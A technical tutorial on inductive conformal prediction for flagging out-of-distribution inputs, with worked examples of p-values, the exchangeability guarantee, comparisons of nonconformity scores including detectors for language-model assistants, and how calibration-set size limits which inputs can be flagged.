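# Flagging out-of-distribution inputs with inductive conformal prediction, and how calibration-set size affects the flags

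## What an inductive conformal detector does and what it guarantees

A machine learning model tends to do well on inputs that resemble its training data, and it can fail badly on inputs that do not. Inputs from the same distribution as the reference data are called in-distribution, or normal, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). For a driving system trained on clear daytime video, a foggy night would be OOD. An inductive conformal detector flags OOD inputs by comparing how strange a new input looks with how strange a held-out set of normal inputs looked. It flags the new input if it ranks among the strangest. The user sets a limit on the false alarm rate beforehand, and the method keeps the average rate within that limit whatever distribution the data follow and however poor the underlying model is. The method offers no comparable guarantee that it will catch OOD inputs.

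Many algorithms can rank inputs by strangeness. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as strange if it takes only a few splits to isolate. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data and measures how far a point lies from it. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) that these scores have no statistical meaning of their own. A score of 0.62 could be rare or routine. Someone has to choose a cut-off, often by intuition or by looking at a plot, and learns how many normal inputs it wrongly flags only once the system is running. The conformal method uses the same scores but removes the guesswork from choosing the cut-off.

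### The procedure

The detector needs a collection of normal examples and a target false alarm rate α, the chosen upper limit on the probability of flagging a normal input.

1. Split the normal examples at random into a training part and a calibration set. The letter n stands for the size of the calibration set alone.
2. Fit a scoring function on the training part. The function takes an input and returns a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the stranger the input looks.
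3. Apply the function to every calibration example and store the n scores.
4. When a new input arrives, compute its score S and its conformal p-value:

   p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as S) / (n + 1)

5. Flag the input if p ≤ α.

The first three steps happen once. After that, each new input costs one evaluation of the scoring function and one search through a sorted list. (Some authors measure conformity instead, so that low scores are the strange ones. Vovk (2012) does so in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. Flipping the sign turns one convention into the other.)

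A small p-value means that few calibration examples were at least as anomalous as the new input. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), which applies the method to the spectra of short-lived astronomical events, explains that a p-value of 0.04 means only 4% of the calibration spectra in the same predicted class are at least as anomalous as the new one. This does not mean the spectrum has a 4% chance of being normal, because that chance also depends on how common OOD inputs are, which the p-value does not measure.

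We can also state this rule as a threshold on S, without p-values. The condition p ≤ α holds exactly when at least (n+1)(1−α) of the calibration scores lie strictly below S. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The detector then flags the input exactly when S exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score, so that score is the threshold. If the calibration set is too small for the chosen α, k is larger than n and there is no such score. The threshold then counts as infinite, and the detector can never flag anything.

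Take n = 19 and α = 0.05, and suppose that the sorted calibration scores are

0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0, 4.7.

Here k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest calibration score, 4.7. Four new inputs would fare like this:

| New score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 8 | 9/20 = 0.45 | no |
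| 4.2 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | no |
| 5.2 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | yes |
| 50 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | yes |

The last two inputs get the same p-value, although one is much stranger, because the calculation uses only ranks. With 19 calibration examples, no p-value can fall below 1/20, so it matters that the flagging rule includes p-values equal to α. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies conformal anomaly detection to language-model agents, flags an input only when its p-value is strictly below the chosen level. With the p-value defined above, 19 calibration examples and α = 0.05, that rule would never flag anything.

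The decision to flag the input that scored 5.2 depends on a single calibration example. If the highest of the 19 calibration scores had been 6, the input would not have been flagged.

### Why false alarms stay within the limit

The guarantee rests on one assumption, exchangeability. A sequence of random examples is exchangeable if reordering the examples doesn't change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2026), a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, gives independent draws from one distribution and draws without replacement from a finite pool as two common sources of exchangeable data. Exchangeable examples needn't be independent. Suppose two values, each 0 or 1, come out as (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each and as (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. Swapping the values changes none of these probabilities, but knowing the first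 value helps predict the second. Successive frames of a video usually aren't exchangeable, because neighbouring frames resemble each other and their order carries information.

Suppose the new input is normal and jointly exchangeable with the n calibration examples. The same scoring function applies to all of them and stays fixed once calibration begins, so their n+1 scores are also exchangeable. If there are no ties, every ordering of the scores is equally likely, so the new score has probability 1/(n+1) of taking each rank from highest to lowest.

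If the new score has rank j, then j−1 calibration scores lie above it and its p-value is j/(n+1). So the p-value of a normal input is equally likely to be any of 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), …, 1. The detector flags the input when j ≤ α(n+1), and the number of ranks that satisfy this is α(n+1) rounded down, which mathematicians write ⌊α(n+1)⌋. Hence

P(flag | the input is normal) = ⌊α(n+1)⌋ / (n+1) ≤ α.

Ties can lower the rate but never raise it. If ties are broken at random, the new score's rank j is still equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n+1. But the p-value counts every tied calibration score as "at least as high", even those that the random tie-break places below the new score. The p-value is therefore at least j/(n+1), so the detector flags no more often than it would without ties.

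This proof holds for every n and doesn't depend on the shape of the data distribution or the quality of the scoring function. It also shows that rounding can lower the false alarm rate below the target α. With n = 19 and α = 0.05, the rate is exactly 1/20, or 5%. With n = 30, it is 1/31, about 3.2%, because 1.55 ranks round down to one. Without ties, the shortfall is always less than 1/(n+1). Vovk's "smoothed" p-value counts each tied score, and the new score itself, with a random weight between 0 and 1, which makes the error rate equal the target exactly. In practice, the shortfall is usually too small to need this correction.

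The +1 in the p-value matters a good deal when n is small. If an engineer with 20 calibration examples sets the cut-off without the +1, so that 5% of them, or one example, lie above it, a new normal input crosses it whenever its score ranks in the top two of 21. The probability of that is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the target. The conformal rule instead sets the cut-off at the largest of the 20 scores, which gives a rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. The +1 also rules out a p-value of zero, which, as *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes, no finite calibration set could justify. Angelopoulos and colleagues recount that users of randomised permutation tests long left out the equivalent +1, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that doing so can badly inflate the error rate in small samples.

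The procedure splits the data because a model usually fits its own training examples better than fresh ones, so those examples get unusually low scores. A threshold based on them would be too low, and normal inputs would cross it too often. The proof would not apply either, because it requires the new input to be interchangeable with the examples it is compared with. The proof also fails if a developer trains two models and keeps the one that does better on the calibration set, because the calibration examples have then influenced the score. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in a popular Python library, including COPOD and ECOD, use scoring functions that do not stay fixed after training. Conformal p-values from such detectors are invalid, even if the developer has split the data correctly.

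### The same argument for labels

Most of the conformal literature is about predicting labels, and OOD detection uses its methods. Angelopoulos and Bates explain the method in *Conformal Prediction* (2023) with an image classifier. For each image, the classifier gives every class a softmax score between 0 and 1. These scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they may be far from the true probabilities. The nonconformity score of an image together with a label is 1 minus the softmax score of that label, so it is high when the softmax score is low.

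Calibration uses labeled images held out from training; Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a moderate number, such as 500. The threshold is again the calibration score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Because a new image's label is unknown, the procedure tries every label and keeps those whose score is at or below the threshold. These labels form the prediction set, and coverage is the probability that this set contains the true label.

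The true label is one of the candidates, and its score is exchangeable with the n calibration scores, which also belong to true labels. By the rank argument it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. If there are no ties, then with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before,

1 − α ≤ coverage = k/(n+1) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The lower bound still holds when scores tie. For the upper bound, Angelopoulos and colleagues add the probability that the new score ties with one of the others. The upper bound means that the method does not achieve its coverage by being far too cautious, so if the prediction sets are large, the model's errors are the cause.

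Suppose there are three classes, α = 0.25, and the n = 9 calibration scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.78. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 7.5, which rounds up to 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.55. A label stays in the set if its softmax score is at least 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | cat |
| B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | cat, dog |
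| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | empty |

Coverage here is exactly 8/10, which lies between the bounds of 0.75 and 0.85. The set for image B is larger because the network cannot separate two of the classes. No label fits image C well enough, so its set is empty. An empty set cannot contain the true label, so a normal input gets one with probability at most α. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026), Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada treat an empty set as a sign in itself that the prediction is unreliable.

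Removing the label from conformal prediction leaves an OOD detector. Vovk makes the connection by treating an example as a single object, whatever parts it has, and collecting all possible objects whose p-value is above α into one set. A false alarm is a normal example that falls outside this set. A detector's coverage is therefore the probability that a normal example's score is at or below the threshold, and its false alarm rate is 1 minus the coverage.

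### Where the method comes from

According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Papadopoulos and others introduced the inductive version, which statisticians now often call split conformal prediction, in 2002. The method draws on older ideas, including Wilks's tolerance regions and rank tests, both from the 1940s. Laxhammar and Falkman brought it to anomaly detection in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010). They were interested in maritime surveillance, where an unexpected stop or an odd route may point to smuggling or an impending collision, and analysts cannot watch every ship.

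Laxhammar and Falkman first used the full version of the method, which has no split, and set it out as an algorithm in their 2012 paper *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*. When a new example arrives, the detector adds it to all the earlier ones, scores each example against all the others, and checks how the new one ranks. It repeats the whole process for each new arrival. The guarantee is the same, since the detector treats the new example exactly as it treats the old ones, and no data have to be set aside for calibration. The detector can also keep new examples as they arrive, although somebody has to make sure that they are normal. As a compromise, Laxhammar and Falkman suggest that a person check only the flagged examples, and that every new example join the pool unless the person confirms that it is anomalous.

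This procedure can require a lot of computation. If a score requires fitting a model to the rest of the pool, then 1,000 stored examples mean 1,001 fits for each new input, and about a million fits for 1,000 new inputs. Label prediction takes even more computation, because the procedure must run again for every candidate label. This is manageable when the score is a distance to the nearest neighbours, but impractical when it comes from a large neural network. The inductive version fits one model once. Laxhammar and Falkman switched to it in *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (2015), and Laxhammar's book chapter *Anomaly Detection* also presents it as the more computationally efficient version.

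The drawback of a single split is that the model cannot learn from the calibration examples, and new inputs cannot be ranked against the training examples. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe compromises that fit the model several times on different portions of the data and score each example with a model that was not trained on it. These methods give finer p-values, but their guarantees are not equivalent to the exact guarantee of a single split.

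### What the guarantee leaves open

The probability in the rank argument averages over the draws of both the calibration set and the new input. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. But someone who runs a detector has one calibration set and one threshold, and may use them for years. Suppose many teams each collect 19 normal examples from the same source and set α = 0.05. Some happen to draw a very unusual example, which gives them a high threshold and very few false alarms. Others draw only typical examples and see false alarms well above 5% of the time for as long as they keep that threshold. Averaged over all the teams, the rate is 5%. A calibration-conditional guarantee is stronger because it holds for the one calibration set in use, except with a small probability δ over the draw of that set. It requires more cautious p-values, and Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these usually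 lead to fewer detections.

The average also covers all kinds of normal input, so a detector with a 5% false alarm rate overall might flag 1% of daytime images and 20% of night-time ones, if night-time images are rare enough. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* reports that at α = 0.05, the false alarm rate among spectra with high anomaly scores was closer to 25%. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because false alarms occur only at high scores and so are more common there than overall. But the 5% figure would still mislead an astronomer who inspects the most anomalous spectra. Every version of the guarantee also assumes that the normal inputs in use still resemble the calibration set.

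Nearly all flags can be wrong even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches all 10. At α = 0.05 it may also flag about 500 of the 9,990 normal inputs. About 98% of the flags are then false alarms, although the guarantee holds. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of normal inputs among those flagged in a batch, would matter more to the person working through the flags. The practical reason to control it, according to *Beyond Validity* (2026), is that false discoveries divert limited resources to needless follow-up. Lowering α reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more OOD inputs, and no fixed α gives a fixed false discovery rate, because that rate depends on how many OOD inputs there are.

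Finally, the rank argument assumes that the new input is normal, so it guarantees nothing about OOD inputs. The detection rate, or power, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and it can be arbitrarily low while the guarantee holds. For example, if the scoring function ignores its input and returns a random number, the false alarm rate stays within the limit, but the detector flags OOD inputs exactly as often as normal ones. If the function always returns zero, all scores tie and every p-value is 1, so the detector raises no false alarms but also detects no OOD inputs.

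Realistic scores fail in subtler ways. Laxhammar and Falkman describe a vessel that follows an ordinary route overall but strays from the usual path on its first stretch. A score that compares whole trajectories averages over the unusual stretch, so most detectors of that kind would probably miss it, even though the deviation is obvious when compared with other traffic in that area. They changed the score, basing it on the most unusual stretch found by sliding a window along the route, and left the calibration and the flagging rule unchanged.

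## Choosing the nonconformity score

Calibration fixes how often a detector flags normal inputs, whichever score it uses, but the number of OOD inputs it catches depends mainly on the score. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, make the same distinction for label prediction, where conformal predictors are automatically valid and the designer only has to worry about making them informative. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) treats the score as the test statistic of a hypothesis test and adds that limiting false alarms often leaves the test with low power.

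The random score from the previous section keeps the guarantee but is no help in detecting OOD inputs, because it flags them only as often as normal ones. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, it flags 50/1000, or 5%, of each.

Now suppose the score does carry some information. Assume that normal inputs' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that OOD inputs' scores follow the same curve shifted up by d, and that the calibration set is very large.

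| Shift d | Detection rate at α = 0.05 | Detection rate at α = 0.01 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.24 |
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 26% | 9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 64% | 37% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 0.98 |

The false alarm rate is the same in every row. With d = −1, OOD inputs look more normal than normal inputs do, and the detector does worse than a random one. AUROC, the usual measure in this literature, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance. It averages over all false alarm rates, including those too high to be acceptable, so it can make a score look better than it would be in use. *Beyond Validity* reports a score with an AUROC of 0.755 that detects only 3.9% of anomalies at a 1% false alarm rate.

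### Distance, reconstruction and confidence

The most direct score is the distance from the new input to the training examples, for instance to its nearest neighbour. Distances between raw images or texts mean little, so developers usually measure them between features, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its input. If normal features have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a point 5 units from the centre is ordinary along the first axis and very unusual along the second. Euclidean distance is 5 in both cases, but Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread in each direction and gives 0.5 and 5. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.944, and Euclidean distance 0.733. The paper's detector is not conformal, but the same distances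 would serve as nonconformity scores. Any such score misses OOD inputs whose features lie among the normal ones.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds it. Conformal detectors for driving systems also use autoencoders. The score relies on a network trained on normal data rebuilding unfamiliar inputs badly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this can fail even for inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. A linear autoencoder, for example, learns a flat surface through the data and rebuilds every point on that surface perfectly.

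If normal data lie on the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal, a linear autoencoder can rebuild (3, 1) as (2, 2), with a mean squared error of 1. It also rebuilds (1000, 1000) exactly, with an error of zero. No calibration score can be lower than zero, so this extreme point gets a p-value of 1, and no α below 1 will flag it. Bouman and Heskes show that a simple non-linear network fails on the same data, and they find similar regions of near-perfect reconstruction when they train non-linear autoencoders on other synthetic datasets.

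If a classifier is already in use, its confidence can serve as the nonconformity score with no extra computation. The usual score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability, so an input looks strange when no label gets a high probability. The energy score, a variant, uses the classifier's outputs before softmax scales them to sum to 1. Both measure how clearly the classifier picks one known label over the others. A normal image that shows two objects may therefore look strange, and an OOD image that resembles one class in a few key respects may not.

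### Transformations that should not matter: iDECODe

A fourth kind of score tests for equivariance, which means that a known change to the input has a known effect on the output. For example, a classifier that recognises cats should still output "cat" when the picture is rotated. If it learned this from rotated training images, it may not do the same for unfamiliar kinds of image. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) uses this failure as the sign of an OOD input.

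For their main image experiments, they trained a network to compare an image with a transformed copy and predict the transformation. Each transformation scaled the image by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, rotated it by a multiple of 90 degrees and shifted its corners by up to an eighth of its height and width. The score is the mean squared error between the transformation's true and predicted parameters. For a classifier, they instead measure the squared distance between its outputs on the original and transformed inputs.

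KL divergence, a common way to compare two probability distributions, gave relatively poor results as the measure of error. It is small when a classifier confidently gives the same right answer twice, but it is also small when the classifier spreads its probability almost evenly over all classes both times, which can happen with OOD inputs.

An OOD image may look normal under one transformation by chance, so iDECODe draws several transformations at random and adds up the errors. The guarantee still holds because each calibration image and each new image gets its own independent draws from the same distribution. An image together with its draws can therefore count as one example, and those examples are exchangeable. Kaur and colleagues prove that the rank argument then holds for any way of combining the errors.

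The experiments used normal images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The table gives the percentage of OOD images detected when the detector flags 10% of normal images. With a random score, the detector would detect 10% in every row.

| OOD images | One transformation | Five | Twenty | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.1 | 93.8 | 97.1 | 55.7 |
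| LSUN (scenes) | 55.7 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet | 60.7 | 70.3 | 73.7 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.8 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 88.6 | 99.97 | 100.0 | 52.8 |

More transformations help on every dataset but require more runs of the model per input. The gain over softmax confidence is very large on house numbers and almost zero on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. One plausible reason for the small gain is that a network can recognize the orientation of an unfamiliar animal about as easily as that of a familiar one. On recordings of everyday sounds, with only 75 calibration clips for each group of classes, the mean AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.55 for softmax confidence, so neither score was very useful.

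In the same experiments, with one transformation, the raw score and the conformal p-value had practically the same AUROC on all five datasets. This has to be so, because converting scores to p-values preserves their order, apart from ties. Calibration added control over false alarms. With 1,000 calibration images, the average false alarm rate stayed below the target for targets from 0.05 to 0.5, and sets of 2,000 to 4,000 gave similar results.

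In another test, with one superclass of CIFAR-100 as normal and the others as OOD, the CSI method reached a mean AUROC of 89.6%, against 80.7% for iDECODe. Kaur and colleagues reply that CSI comes with no guarantee. This is a weak defence of their score, because anyone could calibrate the CSI score in the same way and have both the guarantee and the better ranking.

No nonconformity score is best in every setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best family of scores depends on the network and on how far the OOD images are from the normal ones. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for nearby OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. On fine-tuned vision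 transformers, scores based on reconstruction or residuals did best. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a case with small photographs where only one of the scores considered detected the outliers effectively, and advises that choosing a score may require domain knowledge. A developer who tries several scores should compare them on data outside the calibration set, for the same reason as when choosing between models.

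### Scoring the input alone or with each label

All these scores can apply to the input alone. When the classes are known, a detector can instead score the input with each possible label and flag it when the prediction set is empty, meaning that every label has a p-value of at most α. Gammerman and Vovk call the largest of these p-values the credibility of the prediction, so the set is empty exactly when credibility is at most α. They expect very low credibility if, for example, the training images are all digits and the new one is a letter.

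Real digits can also get empty prediction sets. One test image in their table shows a 6, but its largest p-value is 1.43%, for the label 4, so at α = 0.05 the procedure rejects all ten labels. On average, up to a share α of normal inputs can get an empty set. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes the extreme case, in which α is 0.2 and 20% of test inputs get empty sets. The empty sets then account for the whole permitted error rate, so most of the other predictions should be correct.

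Empty sets usually account for only part of the error rate α, because a set can also be wrong by containing only false labels. The empty-set rule therefore usually flags fewer in-distribution inputs than α allows. Let A(x, y) be the score of input x with label y, and let q be the threshold computed from the true labels of the calibration examples. The set is empty when the lowest A(x, y) over all labels exceeds q. We could instead score each input by its lowest A(x, y) and compute the threshold from these scores on the same calibration examples. The lowest scores are never higher than the true-label scores, so the new threshold is at most q. At the same α, the detector then flags every input that the empty-set rule flags, and possibly more. With the softmax score, the lowest A(x, y) is 1 minus the highest softmax score, which is the confidence score described earlier.

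In return, the rule gives a prediction set that distinguishes novel inputs from ambiguous ones. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) treat an empty set as a novelty rejection and, when there are two classes, a set with both labels as an ambiguity rejection. A large set means that the input fits several classes well enough for their labels to be included. For example, a blurred photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog may be normal, and the set {cat, dog} describes it correctly. Flagging large sets as OOD would wrongly flag ambiguous normal inputs, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often a set is large.

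This reading depends on the score, however, and softmax scores can reverse it. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) explains that this happens because a classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. By Bayes' rule this equals p(x|y)p(y)/p(x), and dividing by p(x) removes information about how rare the input is. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, the label score keeps labels with p(y|x) of at least 0.6, and the density score keeps labels with p(x|y) of at least 0.05.

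| Image | p(x given cat) | p(x given dog) | p(cat given x) | Set from p(y given x) | Set from p(x given y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.998 | cat | cat |
| Could be either | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.53 | empty | cat, dog |
| Aeroplane | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.999 | cat | empty |

The label score gives the ambiguous animal an empty set and confidently labels the aeroplane "cat". The density score gets both right. Hechtlinger and colleagues note that the estimated densities needn't be accurate as long as they rank inputs roughly correctly. They also set a separate threshold for each class, which requires enough calibration examples in every class.

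Their method had drawbacks on ImageNet, where they estimated a density for each of the 1,000 classes from 2,048 features per image. When they asked for only 50% coverage, the sets still held 2.7 labels on average, and a quarter of ordinary validation images got an empty set.

### Two scores for language models

Language models need OOD detectors because companies deploy them for narrow purposes. An assistant for online orders should not give medical advice, and a detector should ideally catch such a request before the model writes an answer. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear classifier on each layer's activations at the last token of the request to separate normal requests from a sample of OOD requests. It keeps the layer whose classifier does best on held-out examples from that OOD sample, then calibrates that classifier's score on normal requests alone. The method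 leaves the language model unchanged and adds about 1.5% to the time of a single forward pass.

They used α = 0.05 and set aside 10% of the normal requests for calibration, but did not report the counts. Most of the tests used different OOD examples from those used in training. The table shows the percentage of inputs flagged with the linear score and with two distance scores on the same layer.

| Normal inputs | Test inputs | Linear | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
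|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation data | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for a reasoning task | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94 | 92 | 67 |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds of banking request | 4 | 18 | 9 |
| 38 kinds of banking request | Paraphrases of normal requests | 13 | 100 | 73 |
| Film reviews | Other film reviews | 6 | 5 | 5 |

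The last row shows the false-alarm rates, which are close to the 5% target for all three scores. In the second row, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than the linear score (0.84 versus 0.75) but flagged nothing. It scored the OOD inputs above most normal inputs but below the highest-scoring 5%, and an input is flagged only if its score falls in that top range.

The linear score flagged 4% of the unfamiliar banking requests, about as many as a random score would. Its AUROC here was 0.45, but elsewhere in the paper it reaches 0.96 on the same collection of requests with Llama-2 7B. The paper does not explain the difference. Li, Wang and colleagues do warn that the method's power depends on how well the OOD examples used in development represent those encountered in use, and a poor match could explain the lower figure.

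Mahalanobis distance flagged all of the paraphrases, which were normal requests that another language model had reworded without changing what the customer wanted. These flags correctly detect a change in distribution, since the wording had changed systematically. But they would be a serious problem for the company, because the assistant can serve these customers. The false alarm guarantee doesn't limit such flags, as it covers only requests exchangeable with the calibration set.

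Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (*Polysemantic Dropout*, EMNLP 2025) expect a specialised model's answers to be harder to change inside its specialty, because the model stores that knowledge more redundantly. Their method switches off the most active neurons in one layer, five at a time up to 30, and uses a second language model to check after each step whether the answer's meaning has changed. The dropout tolerance is the share of neurons needed to change the answer, and the nonconformity score is 1 minus that share. They do this in three layers and merge the three p-values by doubling their average. Vovk and Wang proved in 2020 that this merging is valid however the p-values depend on one another.

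The experiments tested two medical models, EYE-LLaMA for eye care and MentaLLaMA for mental health, using 20% of the normal questions for calibration and 80% for testing. The number of questions is not reported. With COVID-19 questions as OOD inputs, the AUROC was 0.83 for EYE-LLaMA and 0.95 for MentaLLaMA. With general medical exam questions, it was 0.91 and 0.96. The earliest of the three layers alone still reached 0.77 and 0.93 on the COVID-19 questions, and 0.83 and 0.94 on the exam questions.

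Several details make these results harder to interpret than the ones for iDECODe:

- The raw score from the earliest layer had an AUROC of only 0.53 for EYE-LLaMA on the COVID-19 questions, against 0.77 for its p-value. The two should be nearly equal. Some answers never change within 30 neurons and so have no score, and different handling of these cases might account for the gap.
- Steps of five neurons allow only about six different scores per layer, so ties are common. If a tenth of the calibration questions change at the first step, no question can get a p-value below 0.1 from that layer.
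- False alarms exceeded the target for MentaLLaMA at high values of α. Gupta and colleagues blame unrepresentative calibration data. But their printed algorithm also leaves out the doubling that their text calls for. With the doubling, even three identical p-values would give a false alarm rate of only about 25% at α = 0.5.
- Multiple-choice answers changed more easily than free-form ones, and one of the two OOD datasets is entirely multiple choice. Part of what the score detects may be the format of the question.

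The method is also slow because one question can require more than a dozen extra answers. When no layer gives a score, which happened for 3% of the EYE-LLaMA questions, the detector treats the input as normal.

### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than which score is chosen. A distance between features measures whether an input leads to unusual features, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and training a classifier only to tell its own classes apart does not require it to learn the features needed to determine that.

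In one of their examples, a network learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then met dogs. Cats and dogs differ in many ways, but none of them had helped to tell cats from trucks, so the features of dogs fell almost entirely among those of cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. To find the limit for any score built on given features, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both normal and OOD features, something a real detector could not do. On difficult OOD images even this classifier made mistakes, and with the largest model they tried, trained on internet-scale data, more than 5% of error remained. (A non-linear classifier might do better, so "limit" is a little strong.)

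A classifier's confidence can be low on normal inputs and high on OOD inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes a classifier unsure even though the photographs are normal. Confidence scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, confidence scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. A conformal detector with α = 0.05 and a large calibration set would use almost the same threshold, so it would detect fewer than 40% of OOD images on average. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such a detector would detect less than 5% of the inputs from one other sentence dataset and less than 8% from a second.

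The popular remedies have limited benefits. Training on sample outliers improved detection on most of the datasets tested, but it made the classifier over 10% less accurate on normal classes in altered conditions, such as noisy images. A separate "anything else" class works only when its training examples resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. Ensembles measure uncertainty about the model itself, which shrinks as normal data accumulate, even though OOD inputs do not become rarer.

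Conformal calibration addresses part of this objection. It tests the hypothesis that the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, which is a question about distributions. Ambiguous photographs cannot push the overall false alarm rate above α, because the calibration set contains such photographs too. But they raise the threshold, so the detector misses more OOD inputs. Calibration also preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot separate dogs from cats if the features do not, and an unflagged input may well be OOD.

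Even a perfect model of the normal data is not enough to choose the best score. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example with a single measurement, where normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. At α = 0.05, scoring values by how improbable they are under the true normal distribution flags both tails, beyond about ±1.96, and detects 52% of OOD values. Scoring by the value itself flags only the upper tail, above 1.645, and detects 64%. If the OOD values were centred on −2 instead, the improbability score would still detect 52%, but scoring by the value itself would detect only about 0.01%. Both scores have a 5% false alarm rate in either case, so the calibration data alone cannot show which is better.

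## Setting aside enough calibration examples for a flag to be possible

Even a perfect score detects nothing if the calibration set is too small. A new input gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/(n+1), when it outscores every calibration example. The detector flags an input only when p ≤ α, so a flag is possible only if 1/(n+1) ≤ α, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

| Target false alarm rate α | Smallest usable n |
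|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |

With 18 examples and α = 0.05, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, which is just too high. The threshold formula gives the same answer: the required rank is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19, and 18 scores have no 19th smallest. The threshold is therefore infinite, and an input that scores a million times higher than any calibration example still passes as normal. This failure is easy to overlook because the software runs without errors and the false alarm rate of zero is within the limit. A developer who tests the detector only on normal inputs will see a perfect record. (An infinite threshold is easier to notice in planning, where it can leave a controller with no permitted action.)

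The minimum number of calibration examples makes a flag possible but not likely. With 19 examples, a new input must outscore all of them, so a single OOD example included in the calibration set by mistake can set a threshold that no new input exceeds. With 39 examples, the threshold is the second-highest score, so one such mistake does much less harm. The false alarm rate also varies widely between detectors calibrated on 19 examples, with a standard deviation of almost 5 percentage points by the formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues give. Choosing inputs from a batch can require still more examples. In a case from *Beyond Validity*, 1,000 calibration examples allow no flags in a batch of 1,000 inputs unless at least ten qualify together.

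### One more example can double the false alarm rate

The average false alarm rate derived earlier, ⌊(n+1)α⌋/(n+1), moves in steps as n grows. At α = 0.05 it behaves like this:

| n | Ranks that lead to a flag | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | none | 0% |
| 19 | top 1 of 20 | 5.0% |
| 29 | top 1 of 30 | 3.3% |
| 38 | top 1 of 39 | 2.6% |
| 39 | top 2 of 40 | 5.0% |
| 58 | top 2 of 59 | 3.4% |
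| 59 | top 3 of 60 | 5.0% |
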